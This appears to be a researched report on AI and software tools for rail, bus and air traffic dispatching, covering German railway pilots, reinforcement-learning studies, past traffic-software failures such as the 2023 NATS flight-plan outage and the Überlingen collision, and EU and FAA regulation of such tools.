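In the arrangement Zieger and Richta describe, the dispatcher reads the advice in a separate window, finds the trains on the main display and decides whether the advice makes sense. The dispatcher then telephones the signaller, who sets the routes but can refuse. Two people therefore check the advice, and the interlocking provides a further safeguard.

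The current process is also slow. Zieger and Richta report that advice goes unused particularly in stressful situations with many conflicts, which is when DB InfraGO most wants it to help. They propose putting the advice into the main system, where the dispatcher would accept or reject it. Accepted recommendations would go straight to the signaller's screen, so the dispatcher and signaller would need to speak only if they disagreed.

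On some lines, no dispatcher monitors the traffic. Richta's colloquium slides show that signallers between Munich and Lindau began using the AI tool's advice directly in 2025. The signaller still checks safety, but there is only one human check instead of two.

#### Field results

DB InfraGO's main field measurement, from the Frankfurt area, covers advice on the order in which trains should merge. Dispatchers followed the advice in 7,183 of 10,231 cases (about 70%). When they did, the train gained an average of 100 seconds against its timetable.

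These results come from real traffic, but dispatchers chose when to follow the advice, which weakens the comparison. They may have rejected it when they knew of a problem that the program had not detected, and those trains might have done worse even if dispatchers had followed the advice. The effect also varied widely between locations and was weak at Frankfurt's main station. A stronger trial would switch the advice on and off at random times and compare all the trains from both periods.

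The figures also predate the slides, since Richta and Deutsch (2024) had already presented the same 70% and 100 seconds in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn later described the improvement on pilot lines as "up to" 100 seconds, which is a weaker claim than an average of 100. Anyone who uses the number in a business case should find out which is right.

The first pilot of ADA-PMB, an AI-based scheduling assistant, began on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, in 2020 and has since ended. A pilot between Frankfurt and Hanau followed in 2022 and was the first with fast, slow and freight trains on the same tracks. According to the task force's report of March 2026, German dispatchers were not yet using AI outside pilots. DB InfraGO planned at least ten pilot lines during 2026 and a gradual rollout from early 2027. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO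 deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* lists four regions where the tool is in use and reports that full integration into dispatchers' workstations is expected by the end of 2027.

### A second tool with a different goal

Train companies also have dispatchers, who look after the companies' own trains, crews and connections. DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, gives some of its dispatchers a tool called KI Dispo, which uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated railway. Richta wrote in August 2025 that control centres in Stuttgart and Munich were using it successfully. The tool can show the effects of a decision up to an hour ahead, and the dispatcher keeps full authority.

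According to Richta and Deutsch, ADA-PMB aims at punctuality across the network, while KI Dispo aims at punctuality for passengers. In the junction example, ADA-PMB could recommend sending B first and KI Dispo could recommend A, so two dispatchers might receive opposite advice about the same trains. The track manager makes the final decision. In its report, the task force describes a "negotiator" component that would let ADA-PMB take the train companies' proposals into account, but doesn't explain how much weight those proposals would carry.

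KI Dispo also depends on its simulator. *Spurplan-4*, a project of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses recorded train journeys to check and improve the simulation. It also investigates deadlocks, in which trains block each other and none can move, because these can appear in the simulator after the AI intervenes. Engineers need to know whether the AI or the simulator caused the deadlock. If the AI caused it, a real interlocking would prevent a collision but leave the trains stuck.

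Pitane Blue (2023), a transport news site, reported that a Deutsche Bahn AI tool had avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in one year across the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich S-Bahn networks. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* confirms that the company introduced an S-Bahn tool in these areas after a pilot in Stuttgart, but it does not confirm the saving. Spread evenly, 58,000 minutes is about 53 minutes per network per day, which would be useful but modest on networks of this size. Without a stated baseline, the figure isn't good evidence that the tool works.

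Deutsche Bahn also plans to give a trained system more direct control. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a traffic management system, now a prototype, that should start operating on Stuttgart's main S-Bahn line in 2029. It would control trains through automatic driving at GoA2, with a driver still in the cab.

### Reinforcement learning in Flatland

Researchers compare many dispatching methods in Flatland, an open-source railway simulator. Trains move across a grid of cells, each with room for one train, and breakdowns block the track at random. The dispatching program must get as many trains as possible to their destinations.

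The simulator leaves out much of a real railway, but it has had some practical use. *Flatland-RL* (2020) reports that the Swiss railway, SBB, adapted some of the best methods from the 2019 benchmark to its own scheduling data. It also concludes that reinforcement learning needed more research before it could be a solid alternative to operations research, the field that includes conventional optimisation.

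The EU-funded project AI4REALNET, which studies AI for operating real networks such as railways, supported *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a weakness in earlier programs, which used one policy for every decision even though a train departs once and then makes many moves along its route. Departures made up less than 15% of the "forward" actions, so the programs got little practice at the decision that determines how crowded the network gets.

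Castagna and colleagues trained two policies. The first decides whether a waiting train should depart now or wait one more step, based on how full the network is and where the train's path would meet others. Once the train is moving, the second decides at each switch whether it should keep to the planned route, take another route or stop.

The policies learned to imitate the choices of a planning program that searched through many possible sequences of moves. The researchers removed data from trains that failed to arrive, so the policies learned mostly from successes. They trained the routing policy first, then held it fixed while they trained the departure policy.

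The learned program was tested in 50 simulations at each of five levels, ranging from 7 to 80 trains. With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planner that finds paths for the trains one after another got the most trains to their destinations. As traffic grew, the learned program overtook it. With 80 trains, the learned program got about half to their destinations, nearly twice as many as the other methods, and on average no more than four were stuck in a deadlock.

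Much of this success comes from keeping trains off the network. Many of the trains that didn't arrive had never departed, because the program held them back until too little time remained. A dispatcher may well prefer a cancelled train to one stuck between stations, but cancellation still leaves passengers waiting. The program is designed to get trains to their destinations without deadlock rather than to minimise delay, and average delay rose as traffic grew.

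The comparison with conventional methods is also limited. The researchers ran every train at the same speed, which put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with 46 at mixed speeds. The conventional planner and the earlier learned program were designed for mixed speeds, and both did substantially worse under the new conditions. The researchers also did not test an exact optimiser like the one in ADA-PMB. The study shows that separating departures from routing helps a learned program in dense traffic, but not that learning beats the best conventional optimisation on a real railway.

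### Why buses bunch

Small delays on a frequent bus route grow by themselves, even without bad driving or planning. Passengers can then wait twenty minutes before two buses arrive together.

In an invented example, buses run every ten minutes, one passenger a minute arrives at each stop, and each takes six seconds to board. A punctual bus picks up ten people at each stop, which takes one minute. A bus that is two minutes late has 12 people to pick up and needs an extra 12 seconds, so its delay grows by 10% at every stop. The bus behind has fewer people to pick up and gets ahead of schedule. After ten stops, the first bus is 5.2 minutes late, the second is 4.7 minutes early, and the ten-minute gap between them has almost gone.

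Bunching makes people wait longer even when the same number of buses run. If passengers arrive at a steady rate, their average wait is the sum of the squared gaps between buses divided by twice the sum of the gaps. With two gaps of 10 minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes. With gaps of 2 and 18 minutes, it is (4 + 324) / 40, or 8.2 minutes, because most people arrive during the long gap.

### Holding buses to even out the gaps

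The usual remedy for uneven gaps between buses is to hold a bus at a stop. If the gap to the bus behind is longer than the gap to the bus ahead, a simple rule holds the bus for half the difference. For instance, if the bus ahead left four minutes ago and the next is 14 minutes away, the driver waits five minutes and both gaps become nine minutes.

Holding a bus for five minutes with 30 people on board delays them by a total of 150 passenger-minutes. If one passenger a minute arrives at each later stop, evening out gaps of 4 and 14 minutes to 9 minutes each saves 25 passenger-minutes of waiting per stop ((16 + 196) / 2 = 106 before, 81 after). The hold saves time overall only if more than six stops remain, or more than two with ten people on board. Operators therefore do best to hold buses early in the route or where few people are on board, and to set a maximum holding time.

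In *A self-coördinating bus route to resist bus bunching*, Bartholdi and Eisenstein (2012) dropped the schedule and held each bus at a control point for a set fraction of the time until the next bus would arrive. They reported improvements on a bus route in Atlanta. The rule does not learn from past data, and a supervisor can calculate the holding time by hand.

A learned policy can account for effects further in the future. In *Dynamic holding control to avoid bus bunching*, Wang and Sun (2020) treated each bus as an agent and used reinforcement learning to decide how long it should wait at stops, with a reward based on the gaps between buses. Their policy took the whole fleet into account and did better than rules that used only local information. They tested it in simulation, where buses always wait as long as the policy specifies, whereas a real driver may leave early because the bus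 is blocking traffic or passengers are getting angry.

### Priority at traffic lights

With transit signal priority, a bus sends a request to a traffic signal controller, which can extend a green light or end a red one early. If a bus would arrive eight seconds after the light turns red and then wait 50 seconds, extending the green by eight seconds spares the bus that wait and delays cross traffic by eight seconds.

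AI can help traffic signals give buses priority by predicting when a bus will reach the junction, which is difficult if there is a stop just before it. If the bus takes longer to load than predicted, the light stays green while the bus is still at the stop. The system also needs data on whether the bus is late, since speeding up a bus that is already too close to the one ahead makes bunching worse. Whatever the prediction, the signal controller must keep the minimum crossing times for pedestrians and never show green to conflicting traffic at the same time.

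Transit signal priority has had mixed results on real streets. *Analysis of Transit Signal Priority Using Archived TriMet Bus Dispatch System Data* (Kimpel, Strathman and colleagues, 2005) examined records from buses in Portland, Oregon, and found that the benefits were inconsistent across routes, times of day and measures of performance. The study is old and covers conventional priority, so it doesn't show how well a newer predictive system would do, but it is a good reason to test each route separately.

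### Routes on demand

An on-demand service has no fixed route. Passengers book a trip, and the software decides which vehicle collects them and in what order. A common method is to try inserting each new request into every vehicle's existing route, discard the options that break a limit on seats, waiting time or detour, and choose the remaining one that adds the least travel time. A pickup that delays three people already on board by four minutes each adds 12 passenger-minutes. A program that handles requests in batches can find better combinations, because the best vehicle for one passenger may be the only one that can reach another passenger.

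In *On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment*, Alonso-Mora, Samaranayake and colleagues (2017) tested their method in simulation on taxi trips in New York City. They calculated that 3,000 four-seat vehicles could serve 98% of the demand with an average wait of 2.8 minutes. However, Manhattan is unusually well suited to ride-sharing because so many people there want to make similar trips at the same time.

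Helsinki's transport authority ran Kutsuplus, a minibus service that passengers booked and software routed, from 2012 until the end of 2015, when it closed the service because of its cost. The routing software worked, but a small fleet spread over a large area can't combine many trips, so each passenger needed a large subsidy.

Routing software can also plan fixed routes. When passengers have no other way home, a plan that drivers can't keep to is a safety problem, as it was for schoolchildren in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023. The plan has to allow realistic times for boarding and traffic, and the operator needs spare vehicles and drivers for days when those times are wrong.

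## What past failures of traffic software show

Most documented failures of traffic software involve conventional automation, which follows rules that programmers wrote. They are still relevant to AI because an AI traffic optimiser takes in the same flight plans and timetables, often has the same kind of backup, and leaves the same controllers, dispatchers and drivers to cope when its output is wrong. Engineers traced several of the failures below to mistakes in the code, but a learned model's failures would be harder to trace.

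Investigation reports are skewed towards crashes and large outages, because those are what authorities investigate. A flow plan that overloads a sector by two flights every Friday is unlikely to be investigated. Machine-learning tools have also been in service for less time than conventional software, and mostly to give advice, so few recorded failures would not be good evidence that they are safe.

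### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

NATS uses a program called FPRSA-R to convert flight plans from a European format and pick out the part of each route in UK airspace. By August 2023 the program had run for almost five years and processed more than 15 million plans, and NATS reports that it had never caused a delay.

At 08:32 on 28 August, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. There was nothing wrong with the plan. The panel that wrote the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that it complied fully with ICAO's rules. EUROCONTROL's system had added extra waypoints (named points along the route), as it normally does. FPRSA-R then looked for the places where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace:

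1. It identified a waypoint called APSOV as the entry point.
2. It tried SITET as the exit point, but rejected it because EUROCONTROL had added it and the airline's original plan did not contain it.
3. It tried ETRAT and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it.

In the original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the flight would pass hours before it reached Britain. The program now had a flight that left UK airspace before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself from the controllers' system, as its designers intended, so that false data could not reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. All of this took less than 20 seconds.

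#### The checks that missed it

More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, a problem the industry knows about. NATS had written a guide for the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, that covered this situation. The software should have ignored any duplicate that came before the flight entered UK airspace. The manufacturer's programmers left that logic out by mistake, and neither company found the omission in testing.

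NATS argues that the failure needed six conditions at once, that nobody can test every combination, and that it only needs to keep applying its existing method well. The panel instead recommended a review of how NATS assures its software. The panel has the better case, because NATS had already described the relevant condition in its guide, and a tester could have turned that description into a test without foreseeing the combination.

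The long record of success is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a system that processes about three million plans a year would encounter a one-in-15-million case roughly once every five years on average. This one took about that long to occur.

The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it protected against a broken server but not against a mistake in the code. NATS told the panel that it uses different software in main and backup for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that doing so for flight plans would cost too much. A cheaper precaution would have been to stop the backup from receiving a plan that had just shut down the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

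#### Six hours to restart

Engineers then restarted the system several times without success. The message switch that feeds FPRSA-R deletes a flight plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R has processed it. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch resent the same plan and FPRSA-R shut down again. The error log did not show which plan was responsible.

The engineer with the authority to restart the hardware was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the manufacturer's engineers had worked out how to isolate the message, although nobody yet knew why it caused the error. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

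Meanwhile, staff entered flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of up to 800. The controllers' system already held data for the next four hours of flights, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed their times and routes. NATS and EUROCONTROL therefore limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00.

Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* cites estimates that cancellations affected 300,000 people, delays of more than three hours affected 95,000, and shorter delays affected another 300,000. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS examined radar data and safety reports for the day and found no safety events caused by the failure.

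Flow management held aircraft on the ground so that controllers would not have to handle flights they had no data for. The fallback kept people safe but processed less than a tenth of the normal volume of flight plans.

NATS first added a filter to block similar plans and corrected the code three weeks later. It calculated that restoring 80% of normal capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, and would increase typing errors. The panel accepted that this was not worthwhile and instead asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements, match its engineers' rosters to demand and explain which systems have different software in the backup.

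The shutdown was clumsy, but the program at least checked that its answer was possible. A learned model given the same plan might have returned a plausible exit point and carried on, unless engineers had added a separate check of its output.

### The Los Angeles control centre failure of April 2014

On 30 April 2014 the FAA's centre for high-altitude traffic around Los Angeles lost its main computer system, ERAM, because of a flight plan for a U-2, a US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that flies at about 60,000 feet. Unnamed insiders told Reuters that the plan was unusually complex, with the aircraft entering and leaving the Los Angeles area several times, and that it came close to ERAM's limit on data for one flight (republished in Carrier Management, 2014).

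Accounts differ on what happened next. The insiders told Reuters that the plan lacked an altitude, that a controller typed in 60,000 feet, and that ERAM still began working through every altitude from the ground up. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported an FAA statement that the system had treated the U-2 as a flight under visual rules below 10,000 feet. In both accounts, ERAM tried to keep the U-2 clear of many airliners that the aircraft would never have come near. The calculation used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights, and the insiders said the system then restarted repeatedly.

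Security experts told Reuters that routine testing should have caught the mistake. Testers commonly enter absurd values, such as an altitude of minus one foot, to check how a program handles them. The experts accepted that a limit on data for each flight was reasonable, but said that one flight exceeding it should never disable the whole system.

Controllers switched to a backup that still displayed aircraft on their screens. They passed flight details to neighbouring centres by telephone and on paper, while the FAA held hundreds of flights bound for Southern California on the ground. The main system returned after 46 minutes, and nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions at Los Angeles International Airport alone.

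The FAA changed ERAM to require an altitude in every flight plan and added memory. According to CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic*, the agency was confident that these changes would prevent the same problem and similar ones. The altitude rule does prevent failures caused by a missing altitude. Extra memory is a weaker remedy, because it lets the system handle more data before it fails but doesn't change what happens when it does. In August 2015 ERAM failed again when a software tool at controllers' workstations overloaded its memory, disrupting thousands of flights over several days.

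An optimiser could fail in a similar way if one unusual flight used up its computing time and delayed the plan for all the others. A time limit like the one on DB InfraGO's dispatching solver is one protection, provided that dispatchers can manage without a plan when the solver doesn't find a good one in time.

### The Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet above southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone while a colleague rested, and he kept moving between two workstations ten feet apart because another aircraft had arrived late.

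Maintenance had disabled the visual alarm that should have warned him of the conflict and had taken the main telephone system out of service. The backup line did not work because someone had programmed it incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on his screen and tried three times to call Zurich, but could not get through.

The last barrier was TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment on each aircraft. The two units exchange data so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the final minute:

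| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, while the controller is busy with the late arrival |
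| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. Both aircraft were now descending towards the same point, and they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. It also lists as a cause that ICAO's regulations and the manuals of the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS described the equipment as a backup to air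 traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller had priority. Each crew acted as its training required, but the Boeing crew had clearer instructions and followed TCAS at once.

The BFU, in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, explained that the design of TCAS allows only one response to an advisory, which is to follow it. ICAO's remedy was to make clear in its procedures that pilots must do so even if a controller tells them otherwise.

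TCAS had the technical independence that ICAO asks of collision avoidance. It did not need the controller, his radar or his telephone, and it gave correct advice. That independence did not help once a crew had only seconds to choose between two sources of instruction. The same problem could arise wherever an AI assistant advises one person while another tool or person advises someone else. When Deutsche Bahn's two dispatching tools disagree, staff have minutes to resolve the disagreement, and the interlocking still prevents a collision. An assistant that works in the separation layer would have neither that time nor that protection unless its designers provided them.

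### The Fort Totten metro collision of 2009

On 22 June 2009, train control equipment caused a collision near Fort Totten station in Washington. This equipment operates below the dispatcher's level, and it is natural to assume that it will catch errors.

The Washington Metro located its trains with track circuits. A circuit sends a signal along a section of rail to a receiver. When a train stands on the section, its wheels divert the signal, and the system treats the track as occupied. Near Fort Totten, faulty electronic modules produced a false signal that reached the receiver even with a train in the way. When a train stopped on that section, the control system treated the track as clear and commanded the train behind, which was running automatically, to continue at speed. That train's operator applied the emergency brake too late. The crash killed her and eight passengers and injured dozens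 of people.

After a similar failure nearly caused a collision in 2005, the Metro's engineers developed a procedure that could detect this fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Metro had never made sure its maintenance staff used the procedure across the network. The section near Fort Totten had been failing to detect trains for five days, since workers replaced a component there. Earlier trains had enough speed to roll through it and be detected again on the next section.

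The board called for removing the faulty type of module and for continuous monitoring to detect when a train disappears from the system. The Metro switched to manual driving immediately after the accident and took many years to return to automatic operation.

A dispatching program that took train positions from the same circuits would also have planned as if the stopped train did not exist. Its plan would have been consistent with the signalling, since both would have relied on the same false data. Layers that look independent on an organisation chart can therefore fail together.

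### Lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 2017

Train drivers on the Cambrian line in Wales see their speed limits on a screen in the cab. On the evening of 19 October 2017 the signalling computer restarted automatically and failed to reload the temporary speed restrictions. The signallers had no reason to suspect a problem because their display still listed the restrictions as active.

The next morning a driver noticed that a familiar speed restriction had not appeared on his screen. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that four trains had passed through the area without the restrictions, and that one had approached a level crossing at 80 kilometres an hour where the limit was 30. Nobody was hurt. The limit was there to give people enough time to cross. With a hypothetical 300 metres of visible track, a person has 36 seconds before a train arrives if it is moving at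 30 kilometres an hour, and 13.5 seconds if it is moving at 80.

No check compared the restrictions on the signallers' display with those that trains were receiving. The investigators recommended more rigorous safety assurance by the supplier and by Network Rail, which manages the track. They also asked for better data recording, because the system had kept too little information to establish exactly what went wrong.

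In the UK flight-plan failure, everyone knew within minutes that the system had stopped. The Cambrian failure lasted all night because the system appeared to be working, and it ended only because a driver knew the route well. After a restart or an update, an optimiser could lose a constraint in the same way, such as the minimum headway at a junction or the capacity of a sector. It would still produce a plan, probably with less delay than usual.

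### The Hong Kong metro test collision of 2019

Early on 18 March 2019, engineers in Hong Kong were testing a new signalling system on the Tsuen Wan metro line while it was closed to passengers. The system had a main computer, an immediate backup and a third computer in reserve. The engineers were practising a switch to the third computer when two trains collided at a crossover near Central station. Both drivers went to hospital, and service on that part of the line stopped for about two days.

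To keep trains apart at a crossover, the system needs data that marks it as a conflict zone, which only one train may occupy at a time. By design, the system did not copy this data to the third computer, which had to recreate it when it took over. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department found that a programming error stopped the computer from doing so, and it therefore allowed both trains to enter. The supplier had not simulated this switchover thoroughly enough before the test on real track. The operator suspended further train tests, and the department required the supplier to correct the software and run more simulations before the tests resumed.

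NATS's backup failed because it was the same as the main system, while Hong Kong's third computer failed at something that the main one did correctly. A backup that works differently avoids a shared fault but can have faults of its own, so engineers have to test it as thoroughly as the main system, including the moment it takes over. In Hong Kong, the test exposed the fault before any passengers were on board.

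### Louisville's school bus routes of August 2023

The public school district in Louisville, Kentucky, had too few bus drivers. It hired AlphaRoute, which sells route optimisation software, to design a plan with fewer routes, and it changed school starting times so that one bus could serve several schools in turn.

The optimiser produced a plan that covered every pupil with the available drivers. On the first day of term, 9 August 2023, buses ran hours late, and the last children got home shortly before 10 p.m. The district closed its schools for more than a week.

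The plan allowed too little time for delays on real routes, particularly at the start of term, when young children are looking for the right bus and drivers are learning unfamiliar roads. Suppose the software allows 30 seconds at each of 15 stops, but each stop takes 90 seconds. The bus finishes its first run 15 minutes late. If it has two more runs like that with no spare time between them, it finishes the last one 45 minutes late. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a plan that makes fuller use of each bus is also easier to disrupt.

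A full rehearsal with drivers at the wheel could have revealed the problem before term began, as could starting with a few schools. Instead, the district changed routes, the timetable and starting times for everyone on the same day. It later adjusted the routes and brought schools back in stages. The following year it withdrew buses from most pupils at its magnet schools, which draw children from across the city, because it still had too few drivers.

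Of all these failures, Louisville's involved the software most like the traffic optimisers now on sale. Nothing crashed, and no component had to break for this to happen, because the software searched for a plan within limits that did not describe the streets well enough. Only the drivers could correct the plan once it was in use, and they could not make up the time.

### Types of failure

The same few types of failure recur across these cases, and some cases belong to more than one.

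| Type of failure | Where it happened | How it could arise in a traffic optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected valid input | UK flight plans, 2023; Los Angeles, 2014 | A rare but legitimate flight or train stops the program or uses up its computing time |
| Shared fault in main and backup | UK flight plans, 2023 | Both copies run the same model, so both make the same error on the same data |
| Silent loss of data | Fort Totten, 2009; Cambrian line, 2017; Hong Kong, 2019 | A vehicle or a limit drops out of the data, and the program produces a normal-looking plan without it |
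| Conflicting instructions | Überlingen, 2002 | Two tools, or a tool and a person, give opposite advice and no rule settles which has priority |
| Plan feasible only on paper | Louisville, 2023 | The formula leaves out boarding time, workload or spare minutes, so staff cannot carry out the plan |

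## Find out which rules and authorities apply

The rules for a traffic optimiser depend mainly on who uses it and how its output reaches the traffic. Whether the software contains AI usually matters less, because most binding rules cover any change to software, equipment or procedures. The European Union has added a general AI law, and the White House has set conditions for AI that US federal agencies use, but neither sets out all the requirements an operator must meet for a transport tool.

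Under any of these regimes, someone first has to decide whether a new tool is important enough to need outside review. In EU air traffic management, the authority decides. On EU railways, the company usually does. For most bus routing software, nobody is required to make this decision.

### Air traffic changes in the EU

Regulation 2017/373 governs organisations that provide air traffic control, flow management and related services in the EU. Its rules on changes apply to the whole "functional system", the people, procedures and equipment that together perform a function. A forecasting tool that flow managers rely on is part of that system, even if it never sends instructions to pilots.

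A change goes through four steps:

1. The provider notifies its competent authority. For most providers this is the national aviation authority. EASA has the role for the Network Manager, the European flow management function that EUROCONTROL performs.
2. The authority decides whether to review the change. It must do so if the severity of the possible consequences, combined with the likelihood that the safety argument is complex or unfamiliar to the provider, is significant.
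3. The provider assesses the change and documents its argument and evidence.
4. If the authority chose to review the change, the provider may bring into service only the parts that the authority has approved. Otherwise it may go ahead once it has finished its own assessment.

A provider's first machine-learning tool should often qualify for review, since its staff will not have made such an argument before.

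The assessment in the third step depends on the service. An air traffic control provider carries out a safety assessment, which covers the risk of harm to aircraft. A flow management provider carries out a safety support assessment, which has to show that its service behaves as specified in the stated conditions. To take an invented example, if a flow management provider shows that its new forecast is within four aircraft of the actual count 95% of the time, the control centre still has to work out what happens the other 5% of the time, when a sector might receive ten aircraft too many. If the two organisations don't exchange this information, both can complete their assessments without anyone examining the overload.

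These requirements may change soon. Under EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), a proposal to revise and simplify both kinds of assessment is due in 2027, and a decision is due in 2028.

Regulation 2023/1768 covers the equipment itself, and offers three routes:

- EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to talk to pilots, to separate aircraft or to prevent collisions.
- An approved design organisation declares that its equipment complies, if the equipment sends or receives signals for communication, navigation or surveillance.
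- Other equipment, including flow management systems, needs a statement of compliance, which the service provider can normally issue itself.

An AI tool that proposes headings to a controller would therefore probably need an EASA certificate, while one that proposes departure delays would need only a statement. None of these documents replaces the change process under Regulation 2017/373, because a product can suit one control centre and not another. EASA sought comments on updated specifications for all three routes between December 2025 and March 2026, according to its list of consultations.

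An airline that plans its own routes with AI falls outside both regulations. It has to manage the change through its own safety management system, which the national aviation authority inspects.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements apply to air traffic software only indirectly. Article 108, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, adds a clause to the EU's main aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, that requires the European Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components.

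The duty therefore falls on the people who write aviation rules, and an air traffic provider has to wait for those rules. The Act's list of aviation products mentions only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, so these requirements can apply to air traffic software only through the aviation rules.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU, amended the Act in July 2026. It adds the same clause to seven more articles of the aviation law, including those on air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. It also made the clauses for aviation and other transport sectors apply from 27 July 2026, so the Commission already has this duty.

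That duty is fairly weak. For industrial machinery, the same amendment requires the Commission to ensure that its new rules reflect the AI Act's requirements. Those rules must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, the Commission only has to take Section 2 into account, and it has no deadline. Leaving out the other topics may matter little, since aviation law already requires management systems and incident reports, but a deadline would have helped operators to plan.

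### EASA's draft rules for AI

EASA is preparing the aviation rules in stages. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations it intends to amend, including 2017/373 and 2023/1768. The first stage was a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI that any branch of aviation could use.

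The proposal deliberately sets two limits, which EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It initially caps how critical an AI system's function may be, and it bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers have to train a model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

The second limit would affect many ordinary tools. A model that retrains itself every night on the day's traffic would not be acceptable, but engineers could retrain it each month, test the new version and then install it. A provider that plans to do this should agree a procedure with its authority early, because each new version could also be a change to the functional system under Regulation 2017/373.

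The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical, and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for such work. Those limits would exclude most of Level 2 from the separation layer. The objection is weaker for a flow management tool whose delays a person can review hours ahead, provided that person has enough time and information.

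#### The second proposal

NPA 2025-07 contains general specifications but doesn't connect them to the rules for air traffic control, flight operations or any other branch of aviation. A second proposal is meant to do that. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that EASA would issue it during 2026. EASA expects the resulting rules in 2027, according to its safety plan.

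The second proposal had apparently not appeared by early September 2026. The paper EASA presented to aviation authorities that month lists the first proposal and a new concept paper among the agency's recent work, but not the second proposal. Until the second proposal is final, air traffic providers have to apply the existing rules on changes and equipment, and can use EASA's concept papers as guidance.

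EASA accepted comments on its new concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026), until 12 August. The paper extends the guidance to Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (methods that reason from explicit rules and knowledge). However, the rules now in preparation are based on Issue 02, which covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. A developer of a reinforcement-learning tool for conflict resolution therefore has draft guidance from EASA, but the first binding rules probably won't accommodate the tool.

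In its September paper, EASA also addresses software that supports safety work without being part of the air traffic system. It suggests that such a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

### The FAA as operator and regulator

In the United States, the FAA regulates aviation safety and also runs air traffic control, through its Air Traffic Organization. In the UK, NATS runs the service and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates it. The FAA set up the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service in 2005 to keep the two roles apart within one agency. This office must approve changes to separation minima, as well as the measures that the Air Traffic Organization proposes for hazards it initially rates as high risk. The Air Traffic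 Organization can approve most other changes itself.

In its five-step safety risk management process, a panel describes the change, identifies hazards, analyses how severe and how likely their effects are, rates each risk against a matrix, and decides how to treat the risks that need it. A high risk must be reduced before the change goes ahead, and a manager with the right level of authority signs to accept the remaining risk.

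If the panel finds no hazards, the organisation can record that finding and proceed, so the panel's membership matters a great deal when it assesses an optimiser. People who think only about separation may conclude that a flow tool is harmless, but controllers who have worked an overloaded sector would probably disagree.

A new system that goes through the FAA's formal acquisition process also needs an in-service decision before national deployment. The FAA first runs the system at one or more key sites and resolves the problems it finds there. For some programmes, a team from outside the programme office also carries out an independent operational assessment. A senior official then decides whether to deploy the system. This process is a useful check, but the official works for the organisation that bought the system and will use it.

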